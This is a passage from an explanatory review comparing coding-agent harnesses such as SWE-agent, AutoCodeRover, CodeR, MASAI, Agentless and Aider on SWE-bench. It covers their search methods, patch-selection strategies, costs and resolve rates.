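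Successful runs were usually short. On the full benchmark, they took a median of 12 steps and cost a median of $1.21, while unsuccessful runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52. The model solved the issue in 266 of the 1,589 runs where it submitted the patch itself (about 17%), but in only 20 of the 630 where the harness submitted unfinished work at the cost limit (about 3%). Yang and colleagues concluded that a higher limit would probably not raise the score much. That seems reasonable for a single long run, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to keep making small edits to a failing approach instead of looking elsewhere in the code.

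SWE-agent solved 32.67% of the issues in Lite in at least one of the six runs, nearly twice the average for a single run. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore write a correct patch for many issues that it failed in any given run, but SWE-agent had no way to compare the finished patches from separate runs and choose the best.

### The full benchmark and a second model

On all 2,294 issues, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47%, about nine and a half times the baseline's 1.31%. This is lower than its score on Lite, as expected, since Lite's issues are easier. Its successful patches added a median of 3 lines, compared with 2 in the developers' fixes for the same issues. Across all attempts, the median was 12 added lines, compared with 7 for the developers, largely because the model left code it had written to reproduce the bugs in the repository.

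Success on Lite also varied between projects. GPT-4 Turbo solved 26.3% of Django issues and 10.4% of SymPy issues, up from 4.4% and 1.3% with retrieval. Django accounted for 30 of the 54 solved issues.

Yang and colleagues had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo, so they also tested it with Claude 3 Opus. Claude solved 13.00% of Lite and 10.46% of the full benchmark, compared with 4.33% and 3.79% in the retrieval baseline. The interface therefore helped a model from another company, though Claude's score on Lite tripled while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by a factor of 6.75.

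Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo when both used retrieval, but lower when both used SWE-agent. One possible reason is that the researchers had watched GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes while they designed the commands. Another is the $4 cost limit per run, which Claude reached in 167 of 300 runs on Lite and GPT-4 Turbo reached in 97 of 300. The results don't show how much each contributed.

Other models gained less. Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, whose weights are openly available, but both did poorly as agents. Llama 3's context window of about 8,000 tokens was too small to hold the instructions, the issue and more than a few turns. This kind of harness depends on a model that can follow a fixed format over many steps and keep track of a long record.

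### Acting through general code

A harness can also let the model use programming languages instead of a special set of commands. OpenDevin, an open-source project since renamed OpenHands, did this with its main agent, CodeAct. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does everything by running shell commands, Python code or instructions for a web browser. A short program can combine several steps, such as a search and an edit, and the model already knows the languages from its training. In the talk *Designing, Building, and Training Effective Software Engineering Agents*, Wang says that CodeAct has a 20% higher success rate than traditional methods and takes 30% fewer actions. These figures are for complex tasks in general, not SWE-bench in particular.

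The two designs still overlap, because CodeAct also has a small library of Python functions for jobs that models do badly with ordinary code. The library includes commands for scrolling through a file and editing from a given line, some of which the developers adapted from SWE-agent. Their rule was to add a function only if the model couldn't easily write the code itself or if the job required calling another model.

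Wang and colleagues tested two versions of CodeAct on Lite, both with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Version 1.5 solved 16.7% of the issues at an average cost of $1.50. Version 1.8 solved 16 more issues, for a total of 22.0%, at an average cost of $1.72.

*UTBoost* (2025) includes leaderboard data for SWE-agent with the same GPT-4o version, which allows a direct comparison. SWE-agent scored 18.33%, solving five more issues than CodeAct 1.5 and 11 fewer than CodeAct 1.8. A general agent with a few special tools could therefore do about as well as SWE-agent, and perhaps somewhat better. SWE-agent solved only one more issue with GPT-4o than with GPT-4 Turbo, so the newer model made almost no difference in this harness.

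Freedom to write any code can hurt the performance of weaker models. CodeAct 1.5 with GPT-4o solved 57.6% of a set of operating-system tasks from another benchmark, AgentBench. With GPT-3.5 Turbo it solved only 11.8%, while AgentBench's own agent solved 32.6% with the same model. Wang and colleagues concluded that general agents need a model that follows instructions well enough. Stronger models may also need fewer special tools. SWE-bench reports that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on Verified in July 2025.

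CodeAct's later scores are not evidence about GPT-4. In *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, Neubig and Wang (2024) report 41.7% on Lite and 53% on Verified after switching to a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier, CodeAct 1.8 had scored 26.0% on Lite with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four points more than with GPT-4o.

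## What did searching by code structure and planning in advance add?

SWE-agent searches code as plain text. AutoCodeRover, which researchers at the National University of Singapore released in April 2024, lets the model search for classes and functions instead. With gpt-4-0125-preview it solved 19.00% of Lite (57 of 300 issues), only three more issues than SWE-agent had solved with the previous version of GPT-4 Turbo, but it used less than a sixth as many tokens. CodeR and MASAI made larger gains in June 2024. Both harnesses split the job into planned stages and wrote a test to reproduce each bug, and both had reported scores of 28.33%.

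### Searching for classes and functions

AutoCodeRover parses the repository into abstract syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest. A file contains classes, a class contains methods (the functions that belong to it), and a method contains statements. A search for a class therefore finds its definition and skips the comments and other files that only mention it.

The model has seven search functions. Two find a class, anywhere in the repository or in a given file. Three find a method, anywhere, in a given class or in a given file. The other two search for code as text. A class search returns only the class's signature, which lists its methods without their contents, because Zhang and colleagues expected very long results to distract the model. A method search returns the whole method, and a text search returns each match with three lines on either side. In SWE-agent's failed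 SymPy run, the model scrolled through a long class looking for code that wasn't there. The class's signature would probably have shown in one step that the code was missing.

The model searches in up to ten rounds. In each round it chooses the searches it needs, often several at once, and the harness adds the results to its prompt. If the model then judges that it has enough code to understand the issue, it lists the places to change. Otherwise it searches again. Searching for every name in the issue at once could bring in more code than the model can use, and searching only once would miss names that first appear in the results.

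A second agent, the same model with different instructions, then writes the patch using the issue, the chosen places in the code and the record of the search. If the patch has the wrong format, does not apply or contains a syntax error, the agent tries again, up to three times. In its standard form, AutoCodeRover doesn't run the project's code.

In one Django issue that it solved, a user wanted the error message from ModelChoiceField, a class for form fields that offer a list of choices, to show the invalid value that someone had submitted. The model searched for ModelChoiceField and a similar class, ModelMultipleChoiceField. It also wrongly guessed that ModelChoiceField had a method called "clean". The class signature listed two methods that the issue had not mentioned, to_python and validate, and the model looked up both in the next round.

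The model found that to_python raised the error without including the value, and that ModelMultipleChoiceField already included the value in its message, which gave it a pattern to follow. The second agent changed to_python to insert the value into the error text. The developers changed the same statement but passed the value as a separate parameter. Both versions pass the tests.

### A similar score for much less money

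On the full benchmark, AutoCodeRover solved 285 issues (12.42%) and SWE-agent solved 286, but AutoCodeRover cost much less to run. It used an average of 37,000 tokens ($0.43) per Lite issue, while SWE-agent used 245,000 ($2.51). These averages include failed attempts, so SWE-agent's figure is higher than the $1.67 it spent on average on the issues it solved. Much of the saving probably comes from AutoCodeRover taking fewer, larger steps, since SWE-agent resends its record with every command.

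AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent both solved the same 31 Lite issues, AutoCodeRover alone solved another 26, and SWE-agent alone solved another 23. If each of the 49 issues that only one harness solved had been equally likely to be solved by either, a gap of about seven would have been ordinary, so AutoCodeRover's lead of three is not evidence that it is better at fixing bugs.

Together, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent solved 80 issues, or 26.67%. Some of the difference in which issues they solved must be chance, since SWE-agent also solved different issues from one run to the next. The model versions differ too, so the results alone don't show that each design suits a different kind of bug. Zhang and colleagues did find some causes in the records. On one Django issue that only AutoCodeRover solved, the model found all three of the methods it needed in a single round. Of the 23 issues that only SWE-agent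 solved, AutoCodeRover failed on most because the model called search functions that didn't exist, such as one to find a file by name. The harness returned an error message, but the model often failed to recover.

Finding the right code remained the larger problem. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover three times on each Lite issue and classified the best attempt. For 29.3% of the issues, the patch changed every method that the developers had changed but was still wrong. For 44.7%, the patch missed at least one of the right places, or the harness produced no usable patch. When the patch was in the wrong file or missing, the issue often named few classes, methods or files, which weakens a search for names just as it weakens BM25.

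### Using tests to find the fault

Spectrum-based fault localization, a debugging technique that predates language models, can help locate a bug when the issue contains no useful code names. It runs the tests and records which functions each test executes. A function that runs in many failing tests and few passing ones is more likely to contain the fault. One common measure, the Ochiai score, is *f*/√(*F*(*f* + *p*)), where *F* is the total number of failing tests, *f* is the number of failing tests that run the function, and *p* is the number of passing tests that run it.

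Suppose a bug makes two of a project's ten tests fail. A function that reads dates runs in both failing tests and in two passing ones, so its score is 2/√(2 × 4), or about 0.71. A function that loads the settings runs in all ten tests and scores 2/√(2 × 10), or about 0.45. A function that prints results runs in one failing test and seven passing ones and scores 1/√(2 × 8), or 0.25. The date function is therefore the first place to look, although the fault could be in one of the others.

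Zhang and colleagues tested a version of AutoCodeRover that shows the model the five most suspicious methods before it starts searching. In one Django issue, a user reported losing data when saving linked records and illustrated the problem with two example classes, Product and Order. Without the list, the model searched for those two classes, which have nothing to do with the cause. With the list, it looked up the third and fifth methods, whose names fitted the report best. The third was the one the developers had changed, and AutoCodeRover solved the issue.

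This version solved 66 Lite issues (22.00%), nine more than the standard one, but the comparison isn't fair. Zhang and colleagues gave it failing tests to analyse that the developers had written for the real fix, and a user with a new bug would not have these tests. The harness also ran them on each patch and had the model write a new patch if any failed, up to three times. The nine extra issues could have come from better localization or from checking patches against the same tests used for scoring. A harness could use the technique without the developers' tests by generating its own failing tests, as CodeR later did.

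### Maps of the code and cheaper searches

*RepoGraph* (Ouyang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of what structural information adds, because it keeps the harness and the model the same. It builds a graph of each repository from its syntax trees. Each node is a line that defines or uses one of the project's own functions or classes. Links connect a definition to the code inside it and to the lines that use it. When the model looks up a name, it receives the lines directly linked to that name, about 12 on average.

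The researchers added the graph to four harnesses and compared the results on Lite with the original harnesses' published scores. One of the four, Agentless, runs its steps in a fixed order, so the researchers inserted the graph's output into each step.

| Harness | Issues solved | Issues solved with the graph | Edited the right files | Edited the right files with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
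| Retrieval baseline | 8 | 16 | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| SWE-agent | 55 | 61 | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 57 | 64 | 62.3% | 69.0% |
| Agentless | 82 | 89 | 68.7% | 74.3% |

Each of these gains is too small to be convincing alone. Agentless solved 12 new issues with the graph but failed on 5 that it had solved without it. However, the score rose by six to eight issues in all four harnesses, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The graph helped more with finding the right file than with finding the right lines. The share of patches that covered all the right lines rose by less than three points in every harness.

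When the harness also returned the neighbours of the neighbours, the average result grew from about 2,300 tokens to 10,500, and Agentless's score fell to 26.00%, below its 27.33% without any graph. Having a model summarise the larger result raised the score to 28.67%. Here too, the harm from surplus code seems to have outweighed the benefit of the extra information.

Moatless Tools, an open-source harness, instead searches code by meaning. The model describes the code it wants in ordinary language, and the harness returns the closest matches. This can work even when the issue contains none of the names used in the relevant code. The harness is also a finite state machine that moves between defined stages, such as searching and editing. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) describes the project as focusing on good tools and relying less on the agent's reasoning.

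Moatless solved 24.67% of Lite with GPT-4o at about $0.14 per issue, slightly more than the retrieval baseline cost. SWE-agent solved 18.33% with the same model at $2.53 per issue. Moatless doesn't run the project's code, so it doesn't need a working installation. A harness can therefore score well above SWE-agent without running code, provided that it finds and edits the right code efficiently.

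### SpecRover and the second AutoCodeRover

SpecRover, from the same university, keeps AutoCodeRover's search and adds steps before and after it. One agent writes a test that reproduces the bug. The searching agent writes a short note on how each function it reads should behave once the issue is fixed. The agent that writes the patch receives these notes with the code, so it has a specific goal for each function as well as the user's general complaint.

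A reviewer agent then runs the reproduction test before and after the patch and judges both the patch and the test, since either can be wrong. If the reviewer rejects the patch, it explains why, and the patching agent tries again. The harness then runs the project's existing tests on approved patches. If the tests fail, the harness repeats the process up to three times, and a final agent chooses among the patches by reading the issue.

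In one case, scikit-learn crashed because a function tried to convert text to numbers in two places. SpecRover's first patch fixed only one. The reviewer ran the reproduction test, got the same error and identified the remaining conversion, and the second patch fixed both.

SpecRover also solved the SymPy issue about the "kind" of a matrix derivative that had exhausted SWE-agent's budget. In its note for the Derivative class, it proposed a new property that returns the appropriate kind, and this became the fix. The reproduction test compared the kind with a piece of text, so it would have failed any patch. The reviewer detected the mistake, rejected the test and approved the patch.

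The reviewer was often wrong on other issues. Of the 119 Lite issues for which SpecRover had a reproduction test, the reviewer accepted both the patch and the test for 52, and only half of those patches were correct. It also rejected 16 correct patches.

SpecRover solved 31.00% of Lite at $0.65 per issue and 19.31% of the full benchmark. These scores can't be compared directly with AutoCodeRover's, because SpecRover ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used GPT-4o only when Claude's service returned an error. Ruan and colleagues also did not test SpecRover with its parts removed one at a time, but they reported that it solved 12 Lite issues that no other leading open-source harness had solved. It solved six of these with its first patch and six only after rejecting an earlier one, so the reviews and tests probably account for part of the gain.

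A June 2024 version of AutoCodeRover gives a better idea of how much the changes helped with an OpenAI model. It ran on GPT-4o and solved 18.83% of the full benchmark, compared with 12.42% for the original on GPT-4 Turbo. *PAGENT* (2025) lists the June version's score on Lite as 30.7% and describes it as a combination of syntax trees, fault localization and repeated refinement of the patch. Ruan and colleagues use the names SpecRover and AutoCodeRover-v2 for the same project, but it isn't clear how many of SpecRover's parts the June version already had.

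The change of model may have contributed, but SWE-agent solved only one more Lite issue with GPT-4o than with GPT-4 Turbo. If the effect was similar here, most of AutoCodeRover's 35 additional fixes came from the new harness.

### CodeR's task graph

AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent let the model choose each step as it goes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *CODER* that a harness should set the main steps at the start. Their system, CodeR, has five agents, each with its own instructions and set of commands. The Manager chooses a plan and submits the result. The Reproducer writes a test that triggers the bug, the Fault Localizer ranks suspicious functions, the Editor changes the code, and the Verifier runs the tests.

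The plan is a task graph, a small data file that lists the agents, their tasks and where each one sends its report. In the standard plan, the Reproducer reports to the Fault Localizer if it triggers the bug and straight to the Editor if it fails. There is also a shorter plan for simple issues. Chen and colleagues designed two more, including one that returns to the Editor after a failed test, but left them out of the experiments to save money. Because the program enforces the graph, the model can't deviate from the plan, as it might if the plan were only text in its prompt.

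Ten of CodeR's commands come from SWE-agent and seven are improved versions of AutoCodeRover's searches, so the Editor can look up a method by name and then edit it by line number. CodeR divides the commands among its agents, so each has fewer to choose from. Another command retrieves the most similar past issue with its patch.

CodeR's fault localization runs the Reproducer's test and the tests already in the repository, but not the developers' hidden tests. It then combines the Ochiai score of each piece of code with the BM25 score of its file. The Ochiai score was weak on its own because a single failing test can run hundreds of functions, many of which get the same score. On 104 issues, the top-ranked function was right about 7% of the time with Ochiai alone, 12% with BM25 alone and 16% with both. These were the only issues for which the Reproducer had written a test that triggered the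 bug and left a usable record of the code it ran, so CodeR had no such ranking for the other two-thirds of Lite.

CodeR solved 28.33% of issues and SWE-agent 18.00%. Both ran on gpt-4-1106-preview, so the gap is not due to a better model. The gap was about the same when Chen and colleagues scored both sets of patches in their own test environment, where CodeR solved 27.33% and SWE-agent 16.67%. CodeR cost $3.09 per issue, 23% more than SWE-agent, and had a spending limit of $8 instead of $4. SWE-agent rarely succeeded in runs that reached its limit, so the higher limit is unlikely to explain a gain of 31 issues.

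CodeR's designers may have given it the command for running each project's tests, which SWE-agent had to find for itself. Arora, Sonwane and colleagues (2024) point out in *MASAI* that fault localization requires this command and that CodeR's records don't show CodeR working it out.

### MASAI's five stages

MASAI, from Microsoft Research India, also divides the work among five agents, but they always run in the same arrangement and don't hold conversations. One learns how to write and run tests in the project, and another uses that knowledge to write a test that reproduces the bug. A third finds the code to edit. The Fixer then writes five patches, and the Ranker runs the reproduction test on each and chooses one.

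The separate step for learning about tests is useful because projects have their own testing conventions. Django, for example, requires new tests to build on one of its own classes. On one Django issue, OpenDevin tried to install a different testing program and ran out of budget. MASAI read the documentation and existing tests, wrote a sample test that worked, and adapted it to the bug.

MASAI's Fixer copies the lines it will change, then writes the new version. If the copy has small mistakes, the harness looks for the closest match in the file. Over 95% of MASAI's patches applied.

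MASAI ran on GPT-4o and cost $1.96 per issue. Arora and colleagues report a score of 28.33%, but *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists 27.33%, a difference of three issues.

| Harness | Model | Resolve rate on Lite | Average cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 18.00% | $2.51 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | 19.00% | $0.43 |
| AutoCodeRover with the developers' tests | GPT-4 Turbo (0125) | 22.00% | $0.47 |
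| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.67% | $0.14 |
| CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 28.33% | $3.09 |
| MASAI | GPT-4o | 28.33% | $1.96 |
| Agentless with RepoGraph | GPT-4o | 29.67% | $0.39 |
| AutoCodeRover, June 2024 version | GPT-4o | 30.7% | – |
| SpecRover | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as a backup | 31.00% | $0.65 |

### Planning, fault localization or reproduction tests?

Chen and colleagues tested CodeR with parts removed, but on only 50 randomly chosen Lite issues. The full system solved 11 of them. It solved 7 without fault localization and 5 without the separate agents and the task graph.

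These numbers favour planning, but they are very small. Even if the version without fault localization lost four issues and gained none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. For the version without agents and a graph, which solved six fewer issues, the probability would be one in 32, or higher if it solved any issue that the full system missed. That version also made 40% fewer requests to the model, so some of its loss may come from doing less work. Because the agents and the graph were removed together, the test can't separate the effect of planning in advance from the effect of giving each agent a narrower job.

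Finding the right files more often explains only a small part of CodeR's lead over SWE-agent. Arora and colleagues counted how often each harness's patch covered all the files in the developers' fix. SWE-agent's did so on 183 Lite issues and CodeR's on 200. SWE-agent solved 54 issues, equal to about 30% of that 183. At that rate, the 17 additional issues would have given CodeR about five more solutions, but it had 31 more. Most of its lead therefore came from what it did after finding the right files, though some of that may still be choosing the right function within them. The gap between finding the files and solving the issue was wider for StarShip, a commercial harness from OpenCSG, which edited the right files in 90.67% of issues but solved only 23.67%.

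The same pattern appears on the 166 issues where MASAI and SWE-agent both edited the right files. MASAI solved 65 of these and SWE-agent solved 48. MASAI and CodeR were close on the 174 issues where both found the right files, with MASAI solving 72 and CodeR 77.

Both harnesses write reproduction tests, which might explain their advantage. But Aider, an open-source coding tool that doesn't write them, did just as well as MASAI on the issues that both tools had located. Aider runs the project's existing tests and starts again if they fail. However, it alternated between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and its developers had specified which tests to run, which also hinted at where the bug was.

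MASAI's own experiment is stronger evidence that reproduction tests help, because it covers all 300 Lite issues and changes only how the harness chooses among the Fixer's patches.

| Patches written | How MASAI chose one | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice needed | 23.33% |
| 5 | At random | 22.28% |
| 5 | The model read the issue and the patches | 23.33% |
| 5 | The model also saw the results of the reproduction test | 28.33% |
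| 5 | A perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 35.00% |

Writing five patches instead of one brought no gain when the model chose among them using only the issue. Using the reproduction test to choose added five points, or 15 issues. With a single patch and no use of the test, MASAI was already five points ahead of SWE-agent with GPT-4o. That lead must come from its other parts, such as the separate search stage and the more forgiving edit format, though no experiment measured how much each contributed. Even with the test, MASAI failed to choose a correct patch for 20 issues where at least one of the five was correct.

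## Why did fixed pipelines with many candidate patches match the agents?

In July 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released Agentless, a pipeline in which the model never chooses its next action. The harness follows the same steps for every issue, collects about 40 candidate patches and submits one. With GPT-4o, the first version solved 27.33% of Lite (82 of 300 issues) at an average cost of $0.34 per issue. SWE-agent had solved 18.33% with the same model at $2.53. In October, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reported that a revised version solved 32.00% (96 issues) at $0.70.

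That was more than any other open-source harness in the comparison, including the June version of AutoCodeRover at 30.67%. Some commercial harnesses did better, such as MentatBot, which reached 38.00% with GPT-4o. On Verified, Agentless solved 38.80%, about the same as AutoCodeRover (38.40%) and far more than SWE-agent (23.20%). All three used GPT-4o.

### From the repository tree to 40 patches

Agentless first gives the model the issue and an indented list of the repository's folders and files, without their contents. The model names the files most likely to need changes. The October version also searches by meaning, as Moatless does, and combines the results with the model's list.

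The harness then gives the model a skeleton of each chosen file, which contains the headers of its classes and functions but not the code inside the functions. The model picks the classes and functions worth examining, and the harness provides their full code. The model then uses this code to choose which lines, functions or classes to edit. The October version repeats this last step with some randomness to get four separate sets of edit locations.

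For each set, the harness builds a prompt from the issue and the code at those places, plus some surrounding lines (ten on either side in the July version). The model writes ten patches per set, or 40 in all. In each patch, it copies the code to be replaced and then writes the new code. The harness searches the file for the copied code, so the model doesn't have to count lines as it did in the retrieval baseline.

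On Lite, the chosen files totaled about 3,400 lines, the chosen classes and functions about 700, and each final set of places about 200. Xia and colleagues measured how often the selected code still contained every place in the developers' fix after each step, and compared several ways of doing each step.

| Step | Method | All the right places included | Lines of code | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
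| Files | Model reads the tree | 78.67% | 3,221 | $0.02 |
| Files | Search by meaning | 70.33% | 3,622 | $0.04 |
| Files | Both (standard) | 81.67% | 3,424 | $0.06 |
| Classes and functions | Model reads whole files | 53.67% | 778 | $0.15 |
| Classes and functions | Model reads skeletons (standard) | 58.33% | 698 | $0.02 |
| Places to edit | Straight from whole files | 47.00% | 208 | $0.18 |
| Places to edit | One set | 50.67% | 189 | $0.06 |
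| Places to edit | Four sets merged into one | 56.33% | 342 | $0.07 |
| Places to edit | Four separate sets (standard) | 48.33–49.67% each | 165–213 each | $0.07 |

The largest drop in accuracy comes when the model chooses classes and functions within the files. In the standard version, it finds the right files for about 82% of issues, but all the right classes and functions for only 58%. Showing it whole files instead of skeletons made this step less accurate and more expensive, even though whole files include everything in the skeletons. Xia and colleagues think the longer prompt confuses the model, which would fit the retrieval and SWE-agent experiments, where extra code also lowered scores.

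Agentless solved 96 issues when the model wrote ten patches from each of the four final sets of code locations. It solved 88 with 40 patches from a single set, and 85 when Xia and colleagues merged the four sets and had the model write 40 patches from the combined code. The merged set included the right locations more often than any separate set, but its prompt was about twice as long. With separate sets, the model also gets several different views of the problem, so a bad choice of locations in one set affects only ten of the patches.

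### Choosing one patch

Agentless runs the project's existing tests on the candidate patches and keeps those that break the fewest. It then runs a test that the model generated from the issue. Among the patches that pass, it submits the one that occurs most often.

To count the copies, the harness parses the code before and after each patch into syntax trees, then prints both versions in a standard layout without comments. Patches that differ only in spacing or comments therefore count as the same patch. Patches that do the same thing with different code still count separately, which can split the vote for a correct fix.

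Suppose a user reports that a function for averaging numbers crashes on an empty list and asks for it to return None, Python's value for "nothing", instead. The 40 patches might fall into four groups.

| What the patch does | Copies | Existing tests | Generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 for an empty list | 17 | Pass | Fail |
| Returns None for an empty list | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Returns None, but also skips negative numbers in other lists | 7 | Fail | Pass |
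| Still crashes | 4 | Pass | Fail |

A simple vote would choose the patch that returns 0. The existing tests remove the seven patches that skip negative numbers, but the patch that returns 0 still has the most copies. The generated test checks for None, so it removes that patch, and the correct one wins with 12 copies. If the generated test had checked only that the function doesn't crash, the patch that returns 0 would have passed and won.

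On Lite, the generated test helped far more than the existing tests.

| How Agentless chose among its patches | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 (25.67%) |
| Existing tests, then vote | 81 (27.00%) |
| Existing and generated tests, then vote | 96 (32.00%) |
| A perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 126 (42.00%) |

These results also explain most of the improvement between July and October. The July version had no generated test and solved 82 issues, about as many as the October version solved without one. The number of issues with at least one correct patch also barely changed, from 123 in July to 126 in October. The team's new search by meaning and separate sets of places therefore made little visible difference to how many issues had a correct patch, and the October version improved mainly because it was better at picking out the correct patches.

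In MASAI, a reproduction test also helped solve 15 more issues, with GPT-4o and only five patches to choose from. The matching number is partly luck, but it makes the gain less likely to depend on some detail of Agentless.

Agentless's score levelled off after about 40 patches per issue because it chose among them by vote. With one patch from each of the four sets, it solved 80 issues, and with ten from each it solved 96. Suppose the model writes a correct patch 10% of the time and one particular wrong patch 30% of the time, and both pass the available tests. Four attempts have a 34% chance of including a correct patch, and 40 attempts have a 98.5% chance. But generating more patches also makes the wrong one more certain to win the vote, unless a better test removes it.

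### How good were the generated tests?

The model writes each test as a script that should print "Issue reproduced" on the original code and "Issue resolved" after a correct repair. It generates up to 40 candidate scripts per issue, and the harness keeps only those that print "Issue reproduced" on the original code. This gave Agentless a test for 213 of the 300 issues.

Xia and colleagues then ran these tests on the developers' own fixes, which are not available to the harness. Only 94 of the 213 tests printed "Issue resolved". The other 119, or 56%, would have rejected a correct repair. Xia and colleagues attribute some of these failures to vague issues, which don't contain enough information for anyone to write a reliable test. A test can also show that something is wrong without checking for the behaviour the developers eventually chose.

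These weak tests still raised the score because the 94 sound ones can overturn a vote for a wrong patch. A faulty test loses an issue only when it accepts some wrong patches and rejects correct ones that would otherwise have won. If it rejects all 40 patches, the harness can ignore it and go back to the vote.

Generating more scripts brought diminishing returns. With one script per issue, Agentless had a test for 100 issues and solved 90 issues overall. With 40 scripts per issue, it had more than twice as many tests but solved only six more issues, mainly because the number of sound tests grew much more slowly than the total. The tests also cost $0.25 per issue, over a third of Agentless's budget. Across Lite, that is $75, or $5 for each of the 15 additional fixes.

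### Was it the pipeline or the number of patches?

The July experiments separate these two sources of gain fairly well. With a single patch and no selection, Agentless solved 70 issues at $0.11 each, 15 more than SWE-agent with GPT-4o and at less than a twentieth of the cost. Generating 42 patches and voting among them raised the total to 78, and checking them against the existing tests raised it to 82. The October version solved another 14.

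About 15 issues of Agentless's final 41-issue lead over SWE-agent came from the fixed steps, and about 26 came from the later changes, mainly generating many patches and choosing among them. This split is rough because SWE-agent's designers had tuned it for GPT-4 Turbo. A different agent might also have benefited from the same selection process. Voting and generated tests don't require a pipeline, although both cost less when each attempt is cheap.

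### The case against letting the model choose

Xia and colleagues argue that the models of 2024 were not yet good enough to direct their own work. An agent has to call its tools in an exact format, and a badly designed or misused tool wastes calls and can mislead the model later. The agent also has many possible actions at each turn and few checks on whether its choice makes sense. After 30 or 40 turns, even a developer reading the record may struggle to find where the run went wrong.

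Another objection to agents is that models are bad at recognising false information. An agent often starts by writing a test to reproduce the bug. If that test is wrong, the agent may trust its result and spend the rest of the run on the wrong problem. Agentless also produced 119 faulty tests, but it uses tests only after the patches are finished. A bad test can make it choose the wrong patch but can't affect how it searches for the bug or writes the patches.

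The strength of this argument depends on whether mistakes accumulate. If an agent had a 3% chance of making a serious mistake on each of 30 turns and could never recover, only about 40% of its runs would avoid one (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). A pipeline with four or five steps has fewer chances to go wrong.

But agents can recover from a wrong first guess, as SWE-agent did in the Pylint run after two failed searches. AutoCodeRover relies on this kind of adjustment when it searches in rounds, and Zhang and Fan describe what can go wrong if the model stops after one search. In one Django issue, a user asks for a comments option in the part of Django that produces news feeds, and mentions a method called add_item. A model might look up only that method, since it seems to be exactly what the user is describing, and miss the code that calls it.

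Agentless can't search again after seeing the code. For about 18% of Lite issues, its list of files lacked at least one that the developers had edited, and no later step could add it. Its four sets of places to edit partly make up for this by letting it try several guesses at once, but all four come from the same list of files.

Agents may have an advantage when the bug is harder to find. Xia and colleagues classified the Lite issues by how much they reveal about the bug's location, and found that about half already identify the file. Agentless did about as well as the closed-source agents when the issue described the location, included an error trace or contained useful keywords, but the agents did better when it gave no clue. Xia and colleagues credit the agents' more complex search tools. A stronger model could also explain part of the difference, since the companies behind these agents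 often did not disclose which model they used.

Agents also recover from mistakes less reliably than the Pylint example suggests. In SWE-agent, the model often failed to recover after a rejected edit. With GPT-4o on Lite, where many issues point to the right file, being able to change course seems to have helped less than generating many patches and using a test to choose among them. This could differ for a model that notices its own mistakes more reliably, or for issues with fewer clues.

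### Aider's six attempts

Another way to use repeated attempts is to stop at the first one that looks acceptable. Aider, which lets programmers edit code through a chat with a model, did this in May 2024. It doesn't let the model run code on its own or explore the repository with search tools. Aider (2024) reports that it resolved 79 issues on Lite, or 26.3%.

Aider shows the model a repository map, a compact summary of the code's classes and functions. To build the map, Aider parses the files into syntax trees and works out which parts of the code call which others. It uses these links to choose what to include, and updates the map during the conversation. After reading the map, the model replies in ordinary text with the names of the files it needs to change. Aider extracts the names and adds the full contents of those files to the chat. Aider identified the correct file for 70.3% of the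 issues, slightly more than the 68.7% for Agentless's July patches.

After each edit, Aider checks for syntax errors and other serious mistakes. It also runs the project's existing tests and gives the model a chance to repair any failures. For the benchmark, the developers added a small program that accepted a patch as plausible if it had no remaining editing errors, syntax errors or failed tests. Otherwise, the program started again from the original code. It alternated between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, starting with GPT-4o, for up to six attempts. If none was plausible, it submitted the one with the fewest editing and syntax problems.

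Aider's developers call the benchmark's hidden tests "acceptance tests". Aider has no access to them, and the developers ran them only on the final patches to calculate the score. A plausible patch can therefore still be wrong, and most were. Aider submitted a patch from its first attempt for 208 issues, and 61 (29%) were correct. For the other 92 issues it submitted a patch from a later attempt, and 18 (20%) were correct.

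The first attempt thus fixed 20.3% of the issues in Lite, and the other five added 6 percentage points. Of the 18 later fixes, ten came from the second attempt and only one from the sixth. The gain from retrying may be slightly smaller than 18 issues, because some of the 92 discarded first attempts could have been correct. If a repository has failing tests before Aider changes anything, even a good patch can look implausible.

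Some of the gain could also come from using two models. In a separate run, repeated attempts with GPT-4o alone resolved 75 issues (25.0%). Claude therefore added at most a few issues, and repeated attempts with one fixed model gave most of the improvement over a single attempt.

### When the hidden tests do the choosing

Aider's 26.3% is a pass@1 score because Aider submitted only one patch per issue, though it could try six times. AutoCodeRover's 26.00% is a pass@3 score, for which Zhang and Fan ran it three times on each Lite issue. Its pass@1 score was 19.00%, and the additional runs raised its cost from $0.43 to $1.30 per issue. On the full benchmark, it scored 12.42% at pass@1 and 17.96% at pass@3.

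Pass@1 and pass@3 scores were easy to confuse. Aider's developers first put AutoCodeRover's pass@3 result in a chart of pass@1 scores, and corrected it eight days later. They said AutoCodeRover's project page had shown the higher number without labelling it clearly.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually run more than *k* attempts and calculate how often a random group of *k* would include a correct patch. For an issue with *c* correct patches among *N* attempts, the estimate is 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two correct patches among ten attempts, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no correct patch. The estimated pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its issues.

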